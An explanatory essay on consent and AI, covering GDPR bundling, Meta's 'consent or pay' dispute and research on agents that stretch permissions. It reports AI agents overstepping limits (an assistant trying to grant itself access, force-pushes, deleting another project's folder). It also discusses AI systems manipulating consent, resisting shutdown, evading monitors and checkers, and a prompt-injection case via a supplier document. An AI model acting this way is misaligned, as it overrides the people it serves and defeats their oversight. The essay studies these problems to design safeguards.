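The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is meant to separate bundled requests for consent before people agree to them. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and that people must give it through a clear affirmative act. A company that has several purposes needs consent for each, and people must be able to withdraw consent at any time.

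Two further rules deal with bundling. A request for consent inside a longer document must be clearly distinguishable from the rest. Courts and regulators judging whether consent was free must also take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on data use that the service didn't need. An AI assistant can answer questions without training on the user's messages, so a company that denied the assistant to everyone who refused the training would struggle to show that the others had agreed freely.

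A parcel company needs an address, but it is harder to say what a general assistant needs, because almost any fact about a person could help it give better answers. The GDPR also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't stop an AI from bundling permission to delete files with permission to sort them. And consent is only one of several legal grounds for using data, so a company that expects people to refuse has a reason to rely on a different one.

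The EU's Court of Justice applied the requirement of an affirmative act in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery with two checkboxes above the entry button. The first, which was empty, allowed sponsors to contact the entrant with advertising. The second, which Planet49 had already ticked, allowed cookies that tracked the entrant's browsing. The court held that leaving a tick in place isn't consent, since the person may never have noticed the box. It also held that clicking the button to enter the lottery didn't amount to agreeing to the cookies.

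People couldn't enter the lottery without ticking the first box, which raised the question of whether a company may make consent to advertising a condition of entry. The German court hadn't asked about that, so the Court of Justice didn't decide it.

### Meta and "consent or pay"

Meta has been arguing with regulators about a similar question for almost three years. In November 2023 it gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between letting the company use their data for personalised adverts and paying a monthly subscription for a version without adverts.

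Someone who accepts adverts with tracking instead of paying a fee shows only that the tracking bothers her less than the fee. If the fee is €10 a month, a person who would pay up to €6 to avoid the tracking accepts it, and so does a person who doesn't mind it at all. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, warned that a fee shouldn't be so high that it coerces people into consenting, according to PPC Land's *EU Data Watchdog*.

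*Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (Meta, 2025) defends offering users a choice between a paid subscription and a free service with personalised adverts. Meta cites a July 2023 Court of Justice judgment, which it reads as allowing a dominant company to obtain valid consent this way. The judgment says that people who refuse consent should get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", but it doesn't settle when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate.

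The European Commission brought its case under a newer law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest platforms. These companies need consent to combine people's data across services, and must offer a less personalised but equivalent service to anyone who refuses. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for offering only the two original options between March and November 2024 (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*). The fine was roughly half a day's revenue, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about €150 billion (Euronews, 2026). The Commission can also impose penalties that keep growing until a company complies, and that threat seems to have had more effect than the fine.

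By then Meta had added a free option with less personalised adverts. In the November 2024 design, users first chose between adverts and no adverts, and then saw a screen telling them they were "all set". The choice between more and less personalised adverts came after that. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) argues that the vast majority of users probably never reached it. (BEUC represents European consumer organisations and has filed complaints about Meta since 2023.)

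In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged Meta's undertaking to give users an effective choice between sharing all their data and sharing less. Meta introduced screens offering this choice in January 2026. According to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads*, Meta says the less personalised adverts use 90% less data. The article also reported that Meta's appeal against the April decision was still under way.

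BEUC accepts that Meta's new version is better, partly because the "all set" screen has gone, but still considers it unlawful. The less personalised option doesn't appear on the first screen, and Meta describes it less favourably. Many users will probably find the personalised option already selected, because Meta carries over their setting from the previous design. People who choose less personalised adverts get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing.

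BEUC argues that Meta doesn't have to interrupt a user just because it has less data about her. Meta could reply that untargeted adverts earn less, so it needs more of her attention to pay for the same service. That may be true, but the law requires an equivalent service, and a company that can make refusing more annoying can influence how many people refuse.

### What a yes covers

Even separate, well-informed consent has to have limits, which lawyers and philosophers call its scope. People state some of these limits, but mostly leave the rest to context and a purpose both sides understand. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who lets a company use her recordings to create a synthetic voice for narrating audiobooks. The company could also use that voice to endorse a politician or give financial advice. Her agreement wouldn't cover those uses, even though they would rely on the same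 recordings.

An AI can also treat permission to collect information as permission to draw conclusions from it. The American retailer Target developed an algorithm that identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. Customers who knew that Target recorded their purchases were unlikely to expect it to work out that they were pregnant.

A person's purpose is an imperfect guide to what they have permitted, because a helpful system can use it to justify more than they had in mind. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of a workplace assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request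 and tried to grant the access itself.

The tester wanted access, but the decision to grant it belonged to the dashboard's owner. One way to prevent this is to let the purpose behind a permission narrow what it covers but never extend it to a new kind of act. That rule would be too strict for everyday use, since someone who asks an assistant to book a flight expects it to enter her passport number without a separate request. The rule makes more sense for acts that are hard to undo or that affect someone else.

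### When an earlier yes seems to be enough

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often an automated reviewer makes this kind of mistake. The company collected 52 real cases in which its coding agent had tried to do something its employees hadn't authorised, and ran them through an early version of the automated check that now replaces most permission prompts. The check let through 17%, or about nine of them.

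In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to a program. The agent tried a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history, and the check treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one similar action as permission for the new one.

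Anthropic had tried to prevent this by instructing the check to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user said otherwise. It also hid the agent's messages from the check so that the agent couldn't argue that the user had implicitly agreed. Further rewording of the instructions didn't produce a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The check works in two stages, and the second made most of these errors. The first stage is a quick filter that missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary work. The second stage reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. It cut false alarms to 0.4% but also let through about a tenth of the overreaching actions that the first stage would have stopped. It seems to have accepted signs of consent too easily when it had more time to look for them.

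With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Somebody also noticed each case, either by refusing the action or by flagging it later, so the least visible kinds of overreach are probably missing. Anthropic acknowledges that the check may be worse than a person who reviews every action carefully. It built the check mainly for people who had switched off permission prompts altogether.

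### Permissions that add up

An agent can stay within each permission it has and still produce a result that nobody agreed to. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* gives the example of an agent with permission to read customer records and to write to a separate marketing platform. Suppose a shop gave it the first permission to answer questions about deliveries and the second to schedule newsletters. When a manager asks the agent to increase sales, it copies the customers' email addresses into the marketing platform. Customers who gave their addresses to hear about their parcels then get adverts.

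A reviewer who checked the two steps separately would find that the shop had authorised both. The problem is the transfer, which no prompt covered. The number of possible transfers also grows much faster than the number of permissions. An agent that can read from 10 systems and write to 10 others has 20 permissions but can make 100 different transfers. If the manager lets it write to one more system, she allows 10 more transfers, probably without thinking of any of them.

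A human employee with the same access could also move the data, but usually has a narrow job and some sense of what colleagues would find odd. An agent may try any combination of permissions that gets the task done.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, deal with this by tracking the information itself. In their example, an agent finds sensitive files in a user's home directory, compresses them and tries to email them to an outsider. Their program, ConLeash, labels the sensitive data and keeps the label in place when the agent compresses the files. If the user has set a rule against sending such files outside, the program blocks the email. Somebody still has to think of the rule, and the shop's customers would have had no chance to write one.

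### Permission passed from agent to agent

Stretched permissions are harder to spot when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent usually has the instruction but not the conversation in which the person gave permission. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code, which can delegate parts of a task to other agents. The second agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its check when the first agent delegates the work, while a reviewer can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for.

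*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes the same problem with robots. A resident asks a household robot to keep the house tidy. It delegates the kitchen to a cleaning robot, which works with a delivery robot to throw out expired food. Each robot has interpreted its instruction reasonably, but most people wouldn't think "tidy" included getting rid of their belongings.

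Small losses can add up over a long chain of handovers. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving a limit the person set, the limit has only a 73% chance of surviving three. A rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it received would help with written limits, but would do little for unwritten ones, which the first agent may never have recorded.

Haklidir proposes that robots calculate when to ask for consent again, using a score from 0 to 1. The score rises with how irreversible the act is, how long ago the person agreed, how many handovers there have been and how vague the permission was. In one example, a patient agreed to "daily care" three hours ago, and a third robot is about to give him medicine. This scores 0.495, just above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot asks him first. Moving his pillow scores 0.215, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

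These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the system on real robots. The score in the medicine example is also close to the threshold. If the robot had arrived two hours earlier, the score would have been 0.445 and wouldn't have triggered a question, even though the patient had said no more about medicine. Haklidir's design partly avoids this problem by separately checking which acts the person authorised, and the system always asks before an act it classes as irreversible.

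Agents can also accept standard terms on a person's behalf, which combines the problems of bundling and delegation. Kadaboina (2026) notes in *Anumati* that, under an American model law on electronic transactions, a contract made by a person's software agent can bind her even if she doesn't know about it. She may therefore have no chance to read the terms, unlike the shoppers in the study by Bakos and colleagues, who could have opened the licence.

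Kadaboina suggests that agents should read the terms clause by clause, record whether they accept each one, and note which clause they checked before every action. An agent could then dispute one clause and keep using the parts of the service that the clause doesn't govern. This would separate the bundled terms only if the company agreed, and a company that profits from the disputed clause could refuse to deal with the agent. The records would show how the agent interpreted the terms, but not whether the person it acts for would have accepted them.

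Withdrawing consent from a chain of agents is also difficult. According to ITPro, an agent's credentials can stay valid for hours after someone revokes the permission behind them. Any agent in the chain that has not yet received the revocation may still act on the old permission.

### Whom to ask

In another of Haklidir's examples, a factory worker agrees to share her workspace with a robot. The robot arranges with a second robot to reroute materials, and the layout around her changes without notice. She agreed to work beside the first robot, but nobody asked her about the change. Under Haklidir's proposal, the system would notify her and wait until she acknowledged the change. That is better than no notice, but she still couldn't refuse the change.

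A system can easily get a yes by asking the wrong person. Suppose an AI assistant wants to record conversations in a kitchen shared by five flatmates, each of whom independently has a 30% chance of agreeing. If any one of them can give permission for everyone, the assistant has about an 83% chance of getting it by asking them all. If it needs permission from all five, its chance is about 0.24%. If one flatmate liked gadgets and was almost certain to agree, and her permission were enough, the assistant would do better still by asking only her.

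Requiring everyone's agreement protects the other four, but it soon becomes unworkable in larger groups. If 100 people each have a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is only about 37%. A single objector could block a change that would help the other 99, or demand payment for agreeing to it.

Not everyone affected by an act has a claim to be asked. If a café uses an AI to improve its menu and a rival loses customers, few people would think the café needed the rival's permission. The flatmates are different because the assistant would be recording their conversations. To tell these cases apart, designers need an account of what each person has a right to control, which is close to the moral baseline they needed to define coercion. A consent requirement doesn't supply that account, and the system shouldn't decide whom to ask by picking whoever is most likely to agree.

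### Permissions with a stated boundary

People who approve an agent's actions can often only allow a tool once or allow it always. Someone who always allows an email tool because it needs to send one brochure has also allowed it to send any file to anybody. Li and colleagues offer options in between. For example, when an agent needs to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder only.

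ConLeash records four things about each permitted action: where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. A later action goes ahead without a prompt only if it stays within the permission on all four. If a user had allowed an agent to read one file in a sales folder, the agent could read another file there, but deleting that file or searching the whole home directory would require a new prompt.

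Li and colleagues tried this with 16 people, who each did some tasks with the new options and others with the usual ones. People chose a standing permission in 46.3% of decisions when it had a boundary, and in 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. Existing permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so people had fewer questions to answer. Fifteen of the 16 preferred the new options, and the other had no preference.

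The study had only 16 participants, recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of them used AI agents every day. Participants could also choose a boundary that didn't suit them. Thirteen had said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and some of them may have clicked on a bounded permission for the same reason. But a careless click on a bounded permission did less damage than one on "always allow", because the agent had to ask again when it reached the boundary.

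The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions containing 291 actions that crossed a boundary as they defined it. ConLeash caught 278, while Claude Code's automated check caught 6. That check looks for actions that are risky in themselves, so the 285 it missed weren't necessarily dangerous. Many of the 291 were ordinary operations in a different folder from the one the user had approved, and some users wouldn't have minded them. But in one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the check allowed it as a routine file operation.

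Participants could also write rules in plain English, and the program correctly enforced 45 of 48. It failed on rules that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". A human assistant would probably ask what that meant, and that may be the best thing for a program to do too.

### The case for broad consent

Asking people to consent to each thing separately would solve the problem of bundling, but it would take up their time, and experience with permission prompts suggests that their attention would eventually lapse. Maurice Sikkink, a technology executive quoted by ITPro, thinks that a consent pop-up at every intermediate step would make agents "almost pointless". He would rather keep an agent inside a clear boundary and make sure people can reconstruct how it got from the request to the result.

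Standard terms also save money. A software company that negotiated with each customer would have to charge more, and most customers would rather have the lower price. Some things can't sensibly be separated, such as an operation and its anaesthetic. Even when they can be, asking about them separately may lead to worse decisions, as it did with Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles.

Medical research allows broad consent. People who donate blood samples to a research collection can't agree to each future study, because nobody has designed those studies yet. American research rules therefore let them agree to a described range of future uses, and the GDPR's preamble accepts consent to certain areas of research under recognised ethical standards. These donors know less about each study than a patient knows about an operation, so they rely on limits to the range of uses and on an ethics committee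 or similar body to oversee how researchers use the samples.

Someone who uses an AI agent for a year can't foresee most of what it will do, so she can reasonably give it broad permission over things she can check and undo, such as edits to files with saved copies. The case for broad permission is much weaker for a clause that lets the company train on her messages. The company already knows what it wants to do, and she could answer a separate question about it in a few seconds. If the company puts the clause in its standard terms instead, it is probably not doing so mainly to save her time.

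## Safeguards on how an AI may ask

An AI has a reason to try to influence a person's answer when it scores higher for a yes than for a no. In the earlier example, the system scored 10 points if the person accepted plan B and nothing if they refused, so a request that raised acceptance from 20% to 60% added 4 points to its expected score. Designers could remove that reason by rewarding refusals as well.

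### Paying the system for a no

Suppose the system earns v(a) if the person accepts an act and k if she refuses. With Y as the probability of a yes, its expected payoff is

v(a) · Y + k · (1 − Y)

which equals k + (v(a) − k) · Y. If k is the same as v(a), the last term is zero and the system earns v(a) whatever she answers. It then has nothing to gain from tiring her out, choosing a flattering frame, spoiling her alternatives or hiding the question in a long document. In principle, this one change covers all four routes to a defective yes.

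The idea comes from research on switching off an AI that has reasons to resist. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an untrusted AI with a finger on a detonator. A capable AI would try to gain control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considered making the AI indifferent to the explosion instead.

Choosing the right k is difficult. If the designers set the reward for a refusal of plan B at 7, a yes is still worth 3 more than a no, and raising acceptance from 20% to 60% gains the system 1.2. If they set it at 12, a no is worth 2 more, and the system gains 0.4 by dissuading the 20% who would have accepted. Suppose each kind of manipulation reduces the system's reward by 1. The system will then manipulate people into accepting if k is below 7.5, and into refusing if k is above 15.

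*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proved a similar result for an AI with a shutdown button. If the AI gets too little reward for being switched off, it will give up some other reward to stop people from pressing the button. If it gets too much, it will give up other reward to get them to press it, and might even do harm on purpose to make them do so. An AI that gets too much reward for refusals could likewise make a useful offer sound frightening.

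The range for k is as wide as 7.5 to 15 only if manipulation substantially reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is only 0.01, k has to be between 9.975 and 10.05. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated car-making agent that is indifferent to its stop button. Designers can build the button so that pressing or disabling it takes substantial physical resources, which the agent would rather use to make cars. A system that writes its own requests has no such obstacle, since a misleading sentence takes about the same resources to write as an honest one.

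Designers could have software calculate the compensation. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* gives a formula for a shutdown button, but reports that people now consider it flawed. The formula includes the negative of one of the system's goals, which the entry warns against ever doing. A system that scores more when a goal goes badly may have a reason to cause that outcome.

Even a perfect k removes the system's incentive to propose plans that people will accept. When the system couldn't change the wording, it chose plan A because 90% of people accept plan A and only 20% accept plan B. If it earns 4 for proposing plan A and 10 for proposing plan B, whatever anyone answers, it will propose plan B to everyone, and 80 people in 100 will refuse and get nothing. It would earn even more by proposing an outrageous plan worth 1,000 that nobody would accept. Someone else would therefore have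 to choose what it proposes.

An indifferent AI also has no reason to ask for consent properly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an exactly indifferent AI's choice is often undefined because its options tie. An honest request and a misleading one can also tie, and the AI might then choose between them based on something trivial, such as which is shorter. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) found that one of the better indifference methods gives an AI no incentive to inform people properly.

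The developer may have a stake in users' answers even if the system doesn't. Suppose a company trains two versions of an assistant, scores each the same whatever users answer, and keeps the version that sells more subscriptions. If it does this every month, it will select for persuasive requests.

### Scoring the act without the persuasion

Another approach lets the AI gain from proposing acts that people would accept, but not from changing whether they accept. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot at a concert that gives wristbands to adults at the door and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot loses a point if it asks for identification, and also if a human check, which covers 1% of guests, finds that it made a mistake.

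If the robot were scored only on its decisions at the door, it would give wristbands to guests who look old enough. But it also earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the guests are underage, and appearances mislead a third of the time, so giving a wristband to a guest who looks too young carries about a 67% chance of losing a point. Because the wristband also lets the robot earn a point at the bar, it gives everybody one.

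Armstrong and O'Rourke's first solution is to score each drink by whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. Handing out wristbands doesn't change this score, so the robot stops giving them to guests it believes are underage. Designers could similarly score an AI by how people would have answered a standard request that somebody else wrote.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this into a general method. It uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a consent request, the arrows would run from the AI's wording to the person's beliefs, then to her answer, then to the AI's score. An AI can have a motive to influence anything on a path between its actions and its score. A path-specific objective leaves a chosen path out of the calculation by scoring each action as if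 the person held the beliefs she would have formed had the AI followed some default behaviour.

If the default is a neutral request, plan B scores 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 however the AI words its own request. Plan A scores 3.6, so the AI chooses plan A and gains nothing from persuasive wording. This is better than rewarding the AI for refusals, because the AI still scores higher by proposing acts that people want.

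One of the paper's experiments shows that such an AI will still use an advantage it didn't seek. An agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short one for 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score assumes the person stays put. But if this agent makes random moves 10% of the time and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant might never set out to mislead a user, yet still act on consent she gave because of an accidental misunderstanding.

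Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommendation service, where it slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an AI's motive to influence people therefore protects them only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. But an AI rewarded for getting quick answers might leave out the risks just to keep a request short.

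The hardest step is deciding which path to leave out. Honest explanation and manipulation both work through a person's beliefs. If designers leave out all influence on beliefs, the AI gains nothing from explaining clearly. If they leave out only manipulation, they need a diagram that separates manipulation from explanation, which again requires defining valid consent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide reality into the parts of a diagram, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that choosing what the AI may not use is a moral decision.

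The default also has to be accurate. If the designers wrongly estimate that 40% of people would accept plan B when asked neutrally, plan B scores 4.0 and beats plan A. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone usually can't provide accurate estimates, so designers also need simulations or further assumptions.

A hypothetical answer also can't replace a real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their first solution doesn't suit cases where people need actual control over the AI. Someone who would have accepted a neutral request but refuses the real one must still be able to stop the act, so the AI would also need her recorded consent.

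Another of their methods scores drinks only for guests a human has checked. A company could adapt it by having an independent person ask a random 1% of users the question and scoring the AI only on those answers. Answers to the AI's own requests would then not count toward its score. But the AI would still have a motive to influence what users believed before the independent person asked them.

### A checker that doesn't hear the arguments

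A company can also have a separate system decide whether the AI has permission, without changing the AI's score. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's own messages or the results its tools return, so the agent can't argue for approval.

Anthropic compared this design with alternatives. The check was worse at recognising overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. When it was given only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it could not tell whether they had agreed without their messages.

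This mainly protects against stretched permissions, although the check still makes mistakes about how far a permission reaches. It also reduces fatigue, because users have fewer prompts to answer. It offers much less protection against manufactured consent. Suppose an agent falsely tells a user that someone has broken into her account, and she types "scan everything". The check receives her instruction and the matching action, but not the lie that led to the instruction. The agent's arguments are hidden from the check so that they can't influence it, but this also removes the evidence of how the agent got her consent.

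A second checker could read what the agent told the user and judge whether the request was fair. The agent's arguments could sway the checker too, so it would need facts from elsewhere, such as the account's login history. Even then, it might not notice that the agent had chosen true facts for their effect.

When Anthropic's check blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session. An early version missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's real cases. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time.

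Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. But limiting attempts matters whenever a checker explains its refusals, because an agent can use the explanations to find a version that passes.

### When the adviser and the asker are connected

The check and the agent in Claude Code are both Claude models, so they may miss some of the same problems. If an assistant makes 10 unfair requests and a checker misses 10% of them, one gets through. If the checker is so similar to the assistant that it misses 60%, six get through, and each is recorded as independently approved. A company could test for this by comparing how often the checker misses unfair requests written by the assistant's model with how often it misses equally unfair ones written by people or other models.

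Using another company's model as the adviser might reduce shared blind spots, but the AI's developer could still profit from choosing a lenient one. Suppose five advisers would approve 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of an AI's requests. If the developer picks the adviser and earns money from approvals, it has a reason to pick the one that approves 90%, even if every adviser gives an honest opinion.

The indifference calculation applies to the adviser too. An adviser who earns £20 when the user agrees and nothing when she refuses has the same motive as the asker to get her agreement. A flat fee removes that motive, but the adviser may still want the developer's business next year. It would be safer for the user or a regulator to choose the adviser, much as the wife could choose her own solicitor under *Etridge*.

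Carey and Everitt mention having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan. A debate could expose a withdrawal fee that a single adviser left out, provided one debater has a reason to look for it. Anthropic's tests are evidence that a checker can catch dangerous or unauthorised acts, but not that it can recognise an unfair request for consent. The case for using a checker to review such requests therefore rests mostly on experience with human advisers.

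### Limits and waiting periods

Rules can also restrict how an AI asks, for example by limiting how many times it may ask. This protects people from being worn down, but it gives the AI a reason to save its requests for the best moment. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of agreeing to each request made on an ordinary morning and a 20% chance of agreeing to one made late at night after a long day. One late-night request is about as likely to get her agreement as a series of eleven morning requests. A limit works better if the user decides when she will consider requests.

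A waiting period can undo the advantage an AI gains by asking when the user is tired, because she has to confirm her answer when she is rested. It does little to help if she has a false belief that nobody corrects, or lacks alternatives.

Waiting doesn't always make people more careful about accepting. In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Grimm and Mengel had people play a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing. People accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered immediately, but 60–80% when they waited about ten minutes. Their anger at the unfair offer probably faded during the delay.

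Accepting was the profitable choice in that game, so the experiment doesn't show that waiting led to worse decisions. But it suggests that an asker could benefit from a delay when a person's first reaction is to refuse. A waiting period should therefore apply only to a yes, and a no should take effect at once.

### Withdrawal and reversible trials

Cooling-off rights work differently, because the agreement takes effect unless the person cancels it. Evidence on how well they protect people is limited. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the American law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses whose customers had such a right and found that customers seldom used it. They may have been satisfied, but some may have forgotten, misunderstood the right or felt awkward about cancelling, and a survey of sellers can't distinguish between these explanations.

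Permission that lapses unless the person renews it would put less of the burden on her. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a stop button that works this way. A control centre sends the agent regular messages, and the agent treats their absence as an order to stop. An assistant's access to someone's email could similarly end after a month without renewal. But if every permission lapsed monthly, renewing them would become another source of fatigue.

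Yan suggests the opposite default for actions that the user can reverse. The assistant would announce an action, start a short countdown and go ahead unless she cancelled, and she could also undo the action afterwards. This would save her from approving small changes one by one, but it would be a bad way to ask for consent to anything important, because looking away from the screen would count as a yes.

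A reversible trial can help with framing, because someone who has let an assistant sort her email for a week can judge from experience and rely less on the assistant's description. But the trial may also make her dependent, as the free invoicing tool did to the shop owner. To be fully reversible, it would have to end by default, restore her folders and delete what the assistant had learned from her messages. An assistant that gains from continued access would have a reason to make that deletion difficult.

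Some procedures protect people only from accidents. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of requiring a user to type a command naming the project she wants to delete. She is unlikely to do that by mistake, but anyone who wants the project deleted can easily type the command. An AI could also tell her what to type, so a typed confirmation is weak evidence that she decided for herself.

### Asking the person to explain it back

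In a teach-back test, the person explains the proposal in her own words, and the asker corrects any mistakes before she decides. This should help when a description is confusing or when important terms are easy to miss in a long document. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues randomly assigned 575 patients facing surgery to a computerised consent process with or without a repeat-back step. Patients who repeated the information back scored about 71% on a test of understanding, compared with about 68% for the others.

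The improvement was small, although the trial compared teach-back with an already structured process. The clinicians also had professional duties towards their patients. An AI that benefits when people agree could coach them to give the right answers, or ask only about the facts that favour agreeing. Someone else should therefore choose the questions, and at least one should be about the best reason to refuse.

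A person can pass a teach-back test and still give defective consent. The shop owner could explain the software company's offer perfectly, but she would accept it because her bookkeeper had closed. Teach-back also takes too long for routine permissions, since 100 prompts at three minutes each would take five hours. It suits a decision about medical records better than one about a temporary file.

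### Rules that people write in advance

A user can also decide before the AI asks, when it has no chance to influence her answer. But in Yan's experiment, people who wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules blocked only about 40% of the assistant's excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those with automated review. After adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20 percentage points fewer than the people who decided on every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than those with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

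The rules did poorly mainly because only 26 of the 140 determined in advance whether an action could go ahead, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". The "never" rules automatically blocked 31 excessive actions. Another 148 excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when an "ask" rule left the decision to them.

Before the simulated day began, participants had also said what they wanted the assistant to do in a set of examples. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule later triggered a prompt about an excessive action that the participant had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these actions. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but the result suggests that a prompt can weaken a preference stated earlier.

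A "never" rule avoids this problem because the AI can't ask, but it can also block actions the person needs. In the study, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still having the AI ask about new ones.

The study gives only limited support for conclusions about rules in general. Participants chose among four broad categories without knowing what the assistant would do, and more specific rules might have worked better. Some people also joined the rule-writing group after the original random assignment. Yan found a similar pattern when excluding them, but that left only 16 people in the group.

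An asker that can't argue with a rule may still influence which rule applies. Yan built a program that uses an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a test of "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, even though nobody had tried to mislead it. To avoid a rule against sending information, a developer could say that a tool "syncs" information instead.

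### Showing what an action adds up to

The last procedural safeguard changes what the person sees when she decides. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy full invoice records into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the filename look fine, so the user can't see the problem from a prompt that shows only this step.

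The study tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers. Each person used one screen and judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, making 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
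| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The screen arranged around the consequence showed that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice records and was about to send it to the auditor, without indicating whether this broke the user's restriction. Nearly three-quarters of the total fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts differently seemed to reduce harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be zero.

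The new screen didn't help with violations that depended on several connected steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these harmful requests whether they saw the log or the summary. The volunteers also saw only an artificial workload in which half of all requests were harmful. Someone who sees one harmful request in 1,000 may stop reading the consequence statement, just as she stopped reading the old prompts.

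This kind of screen can protect people from an agent that stretches its permissions and from the agent's choice of framing, as long as the agent doesn't write the summary. In the proposed system, a separate monitor tracks where information came from and ignores the agent's account. In tests without human reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations, reported that it lacked the evidence to judge six, and missed seven. A summary that left out one of those seven might reassure people when it should warn them. The researchers say a future study should test whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

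The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The tests assumed that the monitor received complete and trustworthy records, so an agent trying to evade it would have a reason to use tools the monitor couldn't observe.

### Patches or a change of incentive?

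Soares and colleagues object to safeguards that penalise particular kinds of manipulation but leave an AI with a reason to search for others. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

By that standard, a waiting period or a checker is a patch when the AI still gains from a yes. Paying for refusals and path-specific objectives come closer to changing the incentive, but each depends on numbers or distinctions that designers may get wrong. The procedures can make those errors less dangerous. Leaving aside the cost of asking, the most the AI can gain from changing its request is

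(v(a) − k) × the increase in Y

Plan B originally offered a gain of 10 × 0.4 = 4. Suppose imperfect compensation reduces the AI's stake from 10 to 1, and limits on wording and timing let it raise acceptance by only 10 percentage points. The gain falls to 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the AI would lose more than that by manipulating people, it has no reason to try, although neither safeguard would have been enough alone.

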